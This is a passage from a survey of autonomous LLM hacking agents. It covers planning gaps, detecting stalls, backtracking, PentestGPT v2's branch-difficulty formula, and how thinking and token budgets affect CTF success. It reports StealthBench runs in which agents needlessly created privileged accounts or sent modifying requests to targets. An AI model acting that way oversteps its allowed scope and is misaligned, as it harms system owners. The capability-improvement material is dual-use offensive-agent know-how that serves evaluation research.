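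A classical planner is certain to find a path if one can be built from the actions in its library, but it cannot use any other actions. When CheckMate runs out of actions, it reports the target as unsolvable, although an action that nobody has added to the library might have worked. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes one attempt to fill such libraries automatically, a system called Aurora that turns reports of real attacks into actions for a classical planner.

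Stevanovic and Wachter did something similar for MulVAL. Language models helped write the rules, and scanners supplied the facts about each target. On 54 web puzzles, the median time to produce a graph was about 25 seconds, and every puzzle got at least one graph with a path to the goal. But on average 83.9% of the paths were unrelated to the planted weaknesses. The graphs covered all the planted weaknesses in 28 puzzles. Average coverage across all 54 was 53.7%, so the other 26 together added only about as much coverage as one fully covered puzzle, and most of their graphs must have missed the planted weaknesses completely.

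Stevanovic and Wachter haven't yet tested whether an agent performs better with these graphs. For nearly half of the puzzles, an agent that relied on its graph would have started with a complete, logically valid plan that left out at least one weakness it needed.

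## Recovering from dead ends

An agent whose plan leaves out the weakness it needs will sooner or later run out of things that work. Take the agent with ordinary access to a web server that wants the data on a separate database server. Suppose it has tried to gain full control of the web server and keeps failing. Recovery takes four steps:

1. Detect that the attempts have stopped producing anything new.
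2. Decide whether a few more attempts are still worthwhile.
3. If they aren't, choose an earlier point to continue from, such as the website's settings file, which the agent noticed thirty actions ago and never opened.
4. Restore what it knew at that point, including where the file is and which account can read it.

An agent may choose another approach and then not follow it. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) describes an agent that sometimes identified a second weakness to try after its first approach failed, but then wrote about unrelated matters, such as the significance of CTF competitions, instead of trying it.

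### Detecting a lack of progress

The simplest test for whether an agent is stuck is exact repetition. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts an agent as stuck if it calls the same tool with exactly the same input at least three turns in a row. One model did this in 12.4% of its runs, and the repetition often seemed to lead it to give up.

A second test in the same study compares the text of consecutive reasoning steps. It uses Jaccard similarity, which for two sets of words $A$ and $B$ is the number of words they share divided by the number that appear in either:

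$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two steps count as stagnant if their similarity is above 75%. If each step uses 40 different words and they share 35, the similarity is 35/45, or 78%, so the test flags them. In one run that the test caught, the model kept writing that it was giving up but failed to stop.

Neither test would reliably detect fixation. The agent that tried 47 times to crack the hashes on the Falafel machine kept changing its word lists and rules, so its commands varied while it repeated the same approach. Lovelace and colleagues therefore don't count a new username, path, word list or command option as a different approach. They identified stalls by reading the end of each transcript and set no threshold for the number of failed actions.

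An agent also has to judge during the run whether it is stuck. *ATOBench* instructs the agent to watch for actions that share a method, a path and a purpose, and for several actions in a row that add no finding and rule out no hypothesis. When that happens, the agent should ask what it has verified, which leads are still valuable, which hypothesis it can now reject and which single action would reduce its uncertainty most. These are sensible questions, but the agent will only ask them if it notices that it is stuck.

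### Deciding whether to persist

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that successful agents took more steps on average than failed ones on the same tasks. The averages were 44.0 and 39.6 steps, across 416 tasks that some of 19 agents solved and others didn't. Without this same-task comparison, failed runs tend to be longer, which makes persistence look harmful. Earlier work cited in the paper found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones.

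This is probably because hard tasks both take longer and fail more often, and the same could be true of the long failed runs in *Reveree*. The reversal doesn't prove that persistence causes success either, since an agent that gives up early will have a short run whatever the reason. But it does mean that a harness shouldn't treat a run as a dead end just because it is long.

### Restoring what the agent knew

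Returning to an earlier approach helps little if the agent has forgotten why that approach looked promising. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) argues that the model's implicit memory is unreliable in large company networks, where a small fact found early may matter much later. The harness can keep a record instead. When PentestGPT v2 leaves a branch (one line of attack in its search tree), it saves a summary of the findings, how difficult the branch looked and what to try next.

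Some harnesses respond to trouble by starting additional agents. In *CTFExplorer* (2026), which gives agents several web targets at once, dead-end runs used many short-lived agents, while successful runs had more rounds of interaction per agent. The researchers think the frequent restarts prevented agents from building on earlier hypotheses. That may be right, but stuck runs are also more likely to start new agents, so the dead ends probably caused some of the restarts.

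### Backtracking in thought and on a live system

When an agent abandons an approach on a live system, its earlier attempts may have changed the target, whereas backtracking inside a chain of thought has no side effects. A record of earlier findings restores what the agent knew, but not the target's earlier state. If five failed guesses have locked an account, the correct password will now fail too, and the agent may reject a correct hypothesis. A crashed service can similarly hide a real weakness.

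Agents also make avoidable changes to the systems they target. *StealthBench* (2026), which measures how discreetly hacking agents work, examines eight runs that found the flag recklessly. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 created a privileged account when an ordinary throwaway account would have proved the same flaw. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained the flag harmlessly, then kept testing by sending a request to change an existing project. The researchers chose these runs deliberately, so they don't show how common such behaviour is. But they found that once an agent had settled on a hypothesis, it tended to reason about how to improve that approach without reconsidering what it might do to the target.

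Not every agent benefits from being able to undo moves without penalty. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) let models take back moves in spatial puzzles. Every model completed more puzzles, but accuracy improved mainly for weaker models, which used the option heavily. The two strongest models rarely used it, and their accuracy fell. Strong models may have fewer errors to undo, though the researchers believe the two strongest could have gained the most from targeted corrections.

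### What DeepSeek-R1 learned about backtracking

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to backtrack in its reasoning without showing it examples. During the training described in *DeepSeek-R1*, the count of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became much more common after step 8,000. However, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, which also gave the model more room to reconsider.

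The finished R1 model solved 61.8% of a set of problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, writing an average of 8,793 tokens of thought. GPT-4o, a conventional model, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. DeepSeek reports that conventional models rarely backtrack and that extra attempts don't make up for this. Taking the most common of 16 answers barely improved GPT-4o's result, even though those answers together used more tokens than a single R1 answer. On the 2024 AIME, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single attempt. DeepSeek attributes GPT-4o's small gains to the answers being independent, which prevents them from building on one another.

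Comparing R1 with GPT-4o, an unrelated model, overstates what R1's training added. DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model built on the same base as R1, is a better comparison. It scored 39.2% on the same competition, half of R1's score.

Majority voting is also a poor proxy for repeated hacking attempts. A vote helps only if the right answer is the most common one, whereas a hacking agent needs to find the flag just once. R1 benefited from fresh attempts, finding the right answer at least once in 64 tries on 90.0% of the AIME problems. DeepSeek acknowledges that a long chain of thought can get stuck in a wrong line of reasoning.

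A model that often reconsiders its reasoning isn't necessarily producing new ideas. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) found that R1 tends to explore new ways of framing a problem early in its reasoning, then keeps returning to those it has already considered. The paper calls this rumination and says that it obstructs further exploration. Rumination resembles fixation but happens before the agent acts. Counting how often the model writes "wait" can't distinguish rumination from a real change of approach.

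### When backtracking beats parallel attempts

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compared backtracking with independent attempts using equal amounts of computing. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute trained very small models on two games, CountDown and hard Sudoku. In CountDown, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and each game has 1,152 possible search paths. The Sudoku puzzles started with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

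For each game, one model learned to backtrack by training on the full record of a search program's work, including its wrong turns. A second model trained only on correct solutions. When tested, the second model made several independent attempts and passed if any was correct.

Independent attempts worked better than backtracking on CountDown at every compute budget, but backtracking worked better on Sudoku. On CountDown, the backtracking model had copied the search program's inefficiencies and also wrote out every step. When the researchers removed one step from the training records, so that the model had to work it out without writing it down, it did about as well as the model that made independent attempts.

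Reinforcement learning then changed the result on CountDown. Qin and colleagues report that the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the games, although the search program it had learned from solved only 57%. The model had learned search strategies that weren't in its training records. The other model's success rate on its first attempt rose sharply to 42%, but its attempts grew more alike, so additional ones helped less.

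The researchers attribute backtracking's success on Sudoku to the game's depth, which also matters in long attacks. Suppose an attack has ten steps with two options each, and the wrong option always fails immediately. An agent that can return to the last good step needs an average of 15 actions. If it has to start over after every mistake and chooses at random each time, each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success.

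But if a wrong option becomes apparent only at the end of the attack, the backtracking agent can't tell which step to redo and has to try about 500 complete paths on average. So backtracking should help most on long attacks where failures are easy to locate. Independent attempts suit short puzzles where a fresh copy of the target is easy to provide. These conclusions are extrapolated from tiny models playing games in which a wrong move never causes damage.

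### A difficulty score for every branch

Tree search is a more systematic way to backtrack, because a program records every branch and decides which one to continue. DeepSeek tried it for training R1 and gave up. Text can continue in far too many ways, and it was hard to train a model that could judge unfinished answers well. An attack offers fewer choices at each point, so the problem is more manageable. In PentestGPT v2, Deng and colleagues keep the tree outside the model and judge each branch by a formula with four signals:

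- Horizon ($\hat H$): how many steps remain, as estimated by the model. The harness rescales the estimates so that the shortest among the active branches becomes 0 and the longest 1.
- Evidence ($E$): the average confidence in the findings along the branch. A speculative idea counts 0.3, a plausible one 0.5, a confirmed weakness 0.8 and verified access 1.
- Context load ($C$): the share of the context window in use.
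- Past success ($S$): the branch's success rate, smoothed so that a few results don't push it to 0 or 1. In the usual form of this smoothing, $s$ successes in $n$ attempts give $(s+1)/(n+2)$.

The harness combines the signals into a difficulty index:

$$\text{TDI} = 0.3\,\hat H + 0.3\,(1-E) + 0.2\,C + 0.2\,(1-S)$$

The agent tries to exploit what it has found when the index is below 0.3 and looks for more information when it is above 0.6. Between those values, the model chooses which to do. If the index is still above 0.8 after three attempts, the harness abandons the branch.

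Suppose a branch has a horizon of 0.8, evidence of 0.5, a context load of 0.5 and four failures without a success. Its smoothed success rate is 1/6, so the index is:

$$0.24 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.2 \times \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.66$$

The agent should therefore scout further on this branch, but the harness doesn't abandon it.

Before it applies these thresholds, the harness has to decide which branch to work on. It picks the one with the highest value of:

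$$\phi(n) + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_n}} - 0.5\,\text{TDI}(n)$$

Here $\phi(n)$ is the branch's promise, an estimate between 0 and 1 of how likely it is to succeed. $N$ is the number of actions so far, and $N_n$ is the number taken on this branch. The middle term favours branches the agent has explored little, and the last term penalises difficulty. After each action, the new promise is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.1.

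If the branch in the example started with a promise of 0.7, four failures reduce that promise to 0.24. After 20 actions in total, four of them on this branch, the branch scores 1.14. A second branch with two actions, a promise of 0.3 and a difficulty of 0.7 scores 1.68. The harness would switch to the second branch even though it looks slightly harder, mainly because the agent has explored it less.

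### Two weaknesses in the index

Rescaling the horizon, the model's estimate of the steps remaining on a branch, can turn a small difference into a large one. In a pilot study, these estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average but ranked the branches fairly well, so Deng and colleagues use only relative values. If the agent has two active branches with estimates of five and six steps, rescaling turns these into 0 and 1. This adds 0.3 to the second branch's index, even though a one-step difference is well within the model's usual error.

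The other weakness is that every branch's difficulty score rises as the context window fills. With the window 20% full, the branch in the example would score just under 0.6, so the model could choose to exploit it. At 90% full, it would score 0.74, although nothing about the target has changed. If all branches share the same context load, the load doesn't affect which one the harness selects, but it brings them all closer to the fixed threshold for abandonment.

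The signal has some basis, since accuracy in following instructions fell in the team's tests of older models, from 94% when the context was 40% full to 61% when it was 80% full. But that is a reason to clear the context, and abandoning a branch doesn't address the problem unless it also frees space. The harness already compresses text once the context is 40% full and removes older parts more aggressively above 70%.

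### How the agent's behaviour changed

Deng and colleagues compared the original PentestGPT with the new version on their 13 practice machines:

| Average per machine | Original PentestGPT | PentestGPT v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Backtrack rate | 8% | 34% |
| Depth before a change of approach | 12.4 steps | 5.1 steps |
| Successful changes of approach | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The new agent left its approaches sooner and much more often. Most of these changes still failed. The agent explored an average of 7.8 branches, which takes at least 6.8 changes, and only 2.6 succeeded. Changing early can also be a mistake, because the agent may be abandoning the right approach. The increase in successful changes is better evidence of recovery, though the two versions also differ in their tools and memory.

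The component tests separate these parts to some extent. The team started with a basic agent and added one part at a time.

| Configuration | XBOW puzzles solved | Machines taken over (of 13) | GOAD hosts taken over (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tools added | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With tree search and difficulty index added | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With memory added | 85% | 12 | 4 |

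Better tools made no difference on the GOAD network, while the tree search gained the agent one more host. That fits the team's claim that planning limits agents on longer attacks, but a difference of one host is weak evidence. The tree search and the difficulty index were also added together, so the gain might come from keeping an organised list of branches and not depend on the formula for choosing among them.

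Some evidence for the index itself comes from the team's runs to tune the harness, which used GPT-4o and a separate set of machines. Without the difficulty penalty in the selection formula, the agent completed 68.4% of subtasks, with a backtrack rate of 12%. With the chosen penalty of 0.5, it completed 73.8%, with a backtrack rate of 34%. Doubling the penalty raised the backtrack rate to 51% but lowered completion to 69.8%, so more backtracking helped only up to a point. The team chose the penalty that did best on these same runs, so the 73.8% probably slightly overstates the agent's performance.

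The exact weights of the four signals seem to matter less. Equal weights gave a completion rate of 71.2%, and the rate stayed within about three points across the combinations tested.

### PlayerTwo and the cost of leaving too soon

The same formula made the agent abandon PlayerTwo's undocumented game protocol after three failed probes. The model estimated that many steps remained because it couldn't predict how much work an unknown protocol would take. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the index can't distinguish a hard but workable path from one that requires a new idea.

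The harness probably abandoned the correct path partly because the agent's context was too full. After three failures without a success, the worst possible values for the other signals are a horizon of 1, evidence of 0.3 and a smoothed success rate of 1/5. Together they contribute 0.67 to the index, so it can pass 0.8 only if the context is more than 65% full. With the context 40% full, the index would have been 0.75 at most, and the harness would have kept the branch. The team doesn't publish the signal values for this run, so this explanation assumes that the harness followed the published formula.

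The harness can reopen an abandoned branch when it finds login details that the branch might need. This rule suits an attack that stalled for lack of a password, but it wouldn't help an agent work out how a protocol behaves.

The tuning runs show how a more patient rule would have performed:

| Rule for abandoning a branch | Attempts wasted on hopeless branches | Branches wrongly abandoned | Subtasks completed |
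|---|---|---|---|
| Index above 0.7 after at least 2 attempts | 2.1 | 8.4% | 71.2% |
| Index above 0.8 after at least 3 attempts (chosen) | 4.1 | 2.8% | 73.8% |
| Index above 0.8 after at least 4 attempts | 5.8 | 1.9% | 73.2% |
| Index above 0.9 after at least 3 attempts | 6.9 | 1.2% | 72.1% |

Raising the threshold to 0.9 would have more than halved the number of wrongly abandoned branches, but it would also have lowered completion by 1.7 points. The best threshold depends on the target. Wrongly abandoning a branch may make no difference when there are several ways in, but on a machine like PlayerTwo it ends the attack. A harness could reduce the damage by returning to the most promising abandoned branch before it stops with budget left.

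### Do reasoning models recover better?

The behaviour figures and the component tests compare harnesses, so they can't be used to answer this question. Deng and colleagues ran the same harnesses with thinking mode on and off, but don't report separate backtrack rates for the two modes.

METR's failure counts come closer to measuring recovery. In them, o1 repeated failed actions much less than GPT-4, although the harness changed along with the model. Liu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Lab compared two models built on the same base. The conventional model, Qwen-2.5-32b-instruct, solved one of 40 puzzles (2.5%), and the reasoning model, QwQ, solved four (10%). Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. The scores also don't show whether QwQ escaped from more dead ends or ran into fewer.

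The clearest comparison of reasoning traces comes from medicine. *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning using a human-in-the-loop reasoning large language model agent* (2025) tested a reasoning model and a conventional model on planning radiation treatment for the same 41 patients. The reasoning model corrected itself 735 times in its written reasoning, and the conventional model never did. The reasoning model also thought through the consequences of a step 1,888 times, compared with 58 for the conventional model, and made a fifth as many formatting errors.

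This is strong evidence of more internal backtracking, but a count of corrections doesn't show how many improved the treatment plan. A model that writes more has more opportunities to correct itself, and some backtracking may never appear in the text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied unusual models that reason in internal numerical states instead of words. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, one version settled on an answer for several steps and then switched to another. Its accuracy was 34% higher on those questions than on the rest.

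Some recent models still have difficulty recovering from errors in their environment. In *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), software errors and failed identity checks often ended runs by Gemini 3 Pro, with little sign of recovery. GPT-5.1 sometimes lost its context, which ended the run unless the agent retried repeatedly and checked its position. The study gives no comparable results for conventional models, so it is unclear from these failures whether reasoning training helped.

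Developers can also train agents to recover from failed actions. According to *Staying on the Attack Path*, Pentest-R1 first learned from more than 500 real multi-step exercises and then practised on interactive puzzles, where it could learn from its own errors. Cyber-Zero avoids the need to build realistic targets by having one model play the attacker and another play the terminal. The resulting records are useful for training because they include errors and attempts to fix them. But if the second model doesn't imitate a terminal accurately, the agent will practise on errors that no real system would produce.

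## What larger thinking and token budgets buy

An agent can use extra tokens to think longer before each action or to take more actions. Most token budgets count both uses together, so it is often unclear from results about "more compute" which one helped.

### Puzzles with and without thinking

In a small controlled test, Shanghai AI Lab ran three models on the 40 CyBench CTF puzzles, once with thinking mode on and once with it off. The first row of the table instead compares two separate models built on the same base, the conventional Qwen-2.5-32b-instruct and the reasoning model QwQ-32b.

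| Model | Solved without reasoning | Solved with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32b-instruct → QwQ-32b | 1 (2.5%) | 4 (10%) |
| Qwen-3-8b | 0 | 2 (5%) |
| Qwen-3-32b | 2 (5%) | 7 (17.5%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 (20%) | 9 (22.5%) |

All four pairs had more successes with reasoning, but no single gap is convincing. Even the widest, 2 successes against 7, would occur by chance about 15% of the time if reasoning made no difference. Across all four pairs, there were 11 successes in 160 runs without reasoning and 22 in 160 with it, and chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 7% of the time. The strongest model in the table solved only one more puzzle with reasoning.

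The gains in the thinking-mode pairs can't come from better security knowledge, because each pair compares the same model with thinking on and off. With thinking on, Qwen-3-8b even did slightly worse on multiple-choice tests of security knowledge, falling from 68.3% to 63.2% on one. The lab concludes that reasoning lets a model apply what it already knows. That is a reasonable reading, but the 15-round limit didn't account for the length of the thoughts, so the results may overstate the benefit of thinking.

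Thinking didn't help with every kind of tool use either. On GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks, Qwen-3-32b scored 33.9% with thinking off and 26.1% with it on.

*SWE-Test* (2026) varied how much a newer model, GLM-5.1, thought while finding vulnerabilities by predicting inputs. With feedback during the task, the model succeeded in 15 of 60 trials at low effort, 17 at medium and 23 at high. Without feedback, it succeeded in 4, 2 and 11 of 60. High effort did best in both conditions, but a gap like the one between 15 and 23 would occur by chance about one time in six. With feedback, navigation failures stayed about level (13 at low effort and 14 at high) while other failures fell from 32 to 23, so the extra thinking apparently helped with something other than navigating the code.

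### Fifty million tokens

The main evidence on longer runs comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports a March 2026 experiment in which AISI and Irregular each ran part of their private task sets with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models released in November 2025 kept solving more tasks as the budget grew, while older ones gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

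According to AISI, many models until recently plateaued quickly because they struggled to track the state of the task, recover from failures and plan far ahead. If that is right, the newer curves are evidence of better planning and recovery, but the curves show only how many runs had succeeded by each budget, and several other explanations would fit the same shape.

Suppose a model forgets everything after every 2 million tokens and starts over, with a 10% chance of success each time. After 50 million tokens it has had 25 chances, so its probability of having succeeded is $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or 93%. Its success curve would rise for a long time without any memory or recovery. A model's curve could also be flat even if it tracks its progress perfectly, because it doesn't know the technique the task requires, or because it gives up early, as Codex did in *Reveree*.

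AISI acknowledges that it can't measure how much of the gain comes from the harness and how much from the model, so the curves are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. Reading the transcripts of runs that succeeded after 10 million tokens would be a better test, because they could show whether the agent recovered from a dead end using something it had learned earlier.

### Ten models on 71 puzzles

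*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses AISI's runs on 71 CTF challenges alongside experiments in other fields. The cyber data cover ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), with five runs per challenge and a limit of 50 million tokens.

That limit allows fewer actions than it seems to, because the count includes the history the model rereads before every action. If the history averages 65,000 tokens, 50 million tokens allow about 770 actions, which is close to Irregular's 1,000 turns. Runs this long also need context compaction, which summarises earlier history. In the team's own experiments, compaction happened whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens. A model that writes poor summaries would therefore gain less from a large budget, even if it planned well.

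All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, including o3, which seems to contradict the idea that older models had reached a plateau. The test for improvement was very lenient, however. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the rate of gain over the last doubling of the budget:

$$g = \frac{y(50\text{M}) - y(25\text{M})}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here $y$ is the success rate in per cent, and a curve counts as still rising if $g$ is at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Each model has 355 runs, five on each of 71 puzzles. Two successes between 25 and 50 million tokens add 0.56 points to the success rate, so $g$ is about 1.9. An older model's curve could therefore count as still rising because of two late successes, even if it looks flat on a chart.

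The difference between generations is much clearer. The team measured how much each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens once it had begun to solve puzzles. This gain had a rank correlation of 0.94 with release date, where 1 would mean that every newer model gained more than every older one.

To find out where the improvement came from, McFadyen and colleagues counted a puzzle as within a model's reach if at least two of its runs solved it. For puzzles of average difficulty, their regression estimates these changes between the oldest model and the newest:

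- The chance that a puzzle is within reach rose by 49 percentage points.
- The success rate per run on puzzles within reach rose by 22 points.
- The output tokens needed to solve a puzzle fell by about 75%, or by 60% on the 27 puzzles that every model could solve.

Newer models therefore gained more from large budgets than older ones did, even though they used fewer tokens on any given puzzle. They solved the easier puzzles with few tokens, and the extra budget helped on harder ones that older models seldom solved at all.

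### Why each doubling adds about the same

AISI found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget $B$:

$$S(B) \approx a + b \log_2 B$$

Each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points, $b$, to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The rate rises 25 points over 4.6 doublings, so $b$ is about 5.4. If the same relation continued, reaching 50% would take another 3.7 doublings, for a total budget of about 650 million tokens.

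AISI's later post *More compute, more capability* offers a reason for this pattern. Across 78 CTFs, the fewest tokens that any of AISI's agents needed grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. If the tasks in a test are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of human time, from minutes to tens of hours, each doubling of the token budget brings the same number of additional tasks within reach. The formula would then describe the mix of tasks as much as how the model works, and a test made up entirely of ten-hour tasks would give a much steeper curve over a narrow range of budgets.

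AISI also estimated the longest cyber task, again measured in human time, that each model could complete with 80% reliability. Raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthened this horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 to 14 hours for the most capable ones. The horizon grew only six- or sevenfold with a budget twenty times as large, so longer tasks are probably harder in ways that more tokens don't fix. Progress between models was also uneven, with newer ones doing worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set.

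### Cost per success

A larger budget can be wasteful even when it raises the success rate. Irregular proposed measuring this by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high with a very small budget because almost every run fails. As the budget grows, the figure falls while more runs succeed, then rises again when the extra money goes mostly to runs that can no longer succeed.

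In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts the same task 100 times and stops each run as soon as it succeeds. Five runs succeed after $1 of spending, another 25 after $2 and another 10 after $4. In the other 60, the agent locks an account early on that it needs later, but it keeps working until the money runs out.

| Limit per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5 | $100 | $20.00 |
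| $2 | 30 | $195 | $6.50 |
| $4 | 40 | $335 | $8.38 |
| $8 | 40 | $575 | $14.38 |

Raising the limit from $4 to $8 spends another $240, all on the 60 runs that would fail anyway. Raising it from $2 to $4 produces ten more successes, at $14 each. Starting new runs with a $2 limit would cost $6.50 per success, provided that each run gets a fresh copy of the target.

AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, to get a good estimate of a model's ability without overspending. In this example, that budget gives a success rate of 30%, although the model can reach 40%. An economical attacker would choose that budget, but an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do needs a larger one. The sums are modest. A run in AISI's experiment cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while a few of Irregular's hardest tasks cost close to $100.

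*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports figures for the rising part of the curve. The researchers ran several models three times on each of 39 CyBench puzzles, with a limit of $2.10 per run that was hidden from the agents. For DeepSeek v4 Flash, they also used the same runs to calculate the results under a $0.80 limit. The success rate was 76.1% at $0.80 and 86.4% at $2.10, while the reported cost per solved puzzle rose from $1.03 to $1.45.

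Those costs are probably about three times the actual cost per successful run. Claude Opus 4.8's bill in the same table is $94.58, which is more than 39 runs at $2.10 could cost, so the bills must cover all three rounds. The cost per solve, however, is the bill divided by the number of puzzles solved in an average round. Dividing by the number of successful runs instead gives about $0.34 at the lower limit and $0.48 at the higher one. The 12 extra successes at the higher limit cost $18.45 in total, or about $1.50 each, which is more than four times the average at the lower limit.

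The larger budget helped a stronger model much less. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the puzzles with an average of 21 tool calls, compared with 145 for DeepSeek v4 Flash. Most of GPT-5.5's successes stayed under the lower limit.

### One long run or ten short ones

A fixed budget can go to one long run or be split across several independent runs. Comparing the two would help to test AISI's explanation of its curves, since a model that makes good use of what it learned earlier should gain more from one long run than from ten independent ones. McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison for five benchmarks but left out the cyber tasks, which came from earlier experiments with a slightly different set-up.

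The closest substitute is TerminalBench, in which agents carry out software tasks on a command line. With a total of 10 million tokens, a single run solved 65.7% of the tasks on average. When the same total was split into ten runs of 1 million tokens, 72.0% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the ten runs. With less than about 5 million tokens in total, the single run did better, because each of the ten was too short to get far.

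Newer models gained less from splitting the budget across ten runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with a single run even at 10 million tokens. This could mean that newer models are better at building on earlier work, or only that they solve more tasks on the first try, leaving fewer for the other nine runs to add. The comparison therefore supports AISI's explanation only weakly, and it involves a different kind of task.

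Smaller models seem to benefit less from repeated attempts after the first few. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) gave Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters up to five attempts at each task in three security benchmarks. More attempts raised the scores, but the gains for the versions trained on hacking transcripts were already shrinking by the fifth attempt.

Long runs also need a way to stop an agent that keeps submitting the same wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues let an agent submit up to 999 answers. If it submitted three or more in a row without using any other tool, a second model checked whether they all meant the same thing and, if so, ended the run. This check catches repeated answers but not repeated tactics, so it wouldn't have stopped the password cracking on the Falafel machine.

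The guard also affects how to read the flat curves in other fields. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, nearly doubling the budget to 30 million tokens raised the success rate by only 0.3 points. But when agents received no feedback on their answers, the guard ended 92% of the runs there before the budget ran out, so a larger limit could not have changed those results. On TerminalBench, where agents used up the budget in 34% of the runs without feedback, all six models were still improving at the limit.

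### When longer reasoning makes things worse

For some questions, accuracy falls as the chain of thought gets longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) constructed several kinds of such questions in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. The simplest kind is how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The answer is always two, but the prompt also includes up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or pieces of computer code.

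With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. When the researchers asked for longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the mathematical distractions and to about 80% with the code distractions. In their written reasoning, models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details, apparently to use everything in the prompt. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and its accuracy with the code distractions improved as it reasoned for longer.

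Longer reasoning may not have caused the largest drop in accuracy. Gema and colleagues also collected five answers to each question without setting a length and ranked them from shortest to longest. On questions with five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek-R1 got 70% of its shortest answers right but only 30% of its longest. This pattern did not appear when they controlled the length, so R1 may have written more because it was already confused.

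Related problems appeared on two harder kinds of question. When models predicted grades from data on students' habits, longer reasoning led some of them to drop sensible assumptions and follow misleading patterns. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, all the models were less accurate in their longer answers. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high, however, on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks.

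None of these were security tasks, but a hacking agent's prompt is also full of irrelevant material, such as version numbers, error messages and old scan output. A model that tries to use all of it could follow a false lead for a long time. The agent can, however, test a suspicion and read the result. AISI observes that extra compute seems to help most where agents can check their own work. *SWE-Test* suggests that checking isn't the whole explanation, since high effort also helped the model when it received no feedback.

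A fixed amount of thinking can be enough for each step even when the whole run benefits from more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues capped each response at 16,000 reasoning tokens because earlier results on a test of expert knowledge peaked at about that level. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found a similar limit across many models on general benchmarks. For models released in each half-year, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, although on most benchmarks that number grew over time.

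Some security tests show no benefit from more thinking. In *Reveree*, Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer reverse-engineering puzzles at the highest effort than at low effort. Kassianik and colleagues found almost no effect on a defensive task in which agents searched security logs to answer 31 questions about two simulated attacks. GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% of the available points at its standard setting and 81.4% at high effort, which cost 14% more.

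Doubling the spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised DeepSeek v4 Flash's score from 73.0% to 73.9%. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that choosing searches carefully matters more in such investigations than the amount of reasoning. They may be right, but tool calls rose by only 11%, so most runs had probably finished before reaching even the lower limit. The questions are also public, and some models could answer a substantial share of them without tools, presumably from memory, so more thinking would do little for those answers.

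*CyberSOCEval* (2025), a benchmark on analysing malware and threat reports, suggests that models may also need training on security data and on worked examples of security reasoning. A model trained mainly on mathematics and code may be able to check a calculation at length but not know which log entry to examine more closely.

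## Comparing single targets with networks under like conditions

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on simulated company networks and on single web applications. The agent completed 31.7% of the network tasks but found and exploited only 16.1% of the flaws in the applications. This doesn't necessarily mean networks are easier, because the agent had up to 500 steps on a network and only 150 on an application, and the two scores measure different things. A fair comparison would keep the attack the same and change only its surroundings, which few researchers have done.

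### What a network adds

Only 43 of the 156 internal hosts in AgentCyberRange's eight networks belong to an attack path, and the other 113 are decoys. An agent solving a puzzle can assume that the target has a weakness, which Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, call a "presumption of guilt". That assumption wastes effort on a network, and the agents in AgentCyberRange spent many steps on hosts with nothing to exploit. An experienced tester would first rank the hosts by the services they expose and by what might lie behind them.

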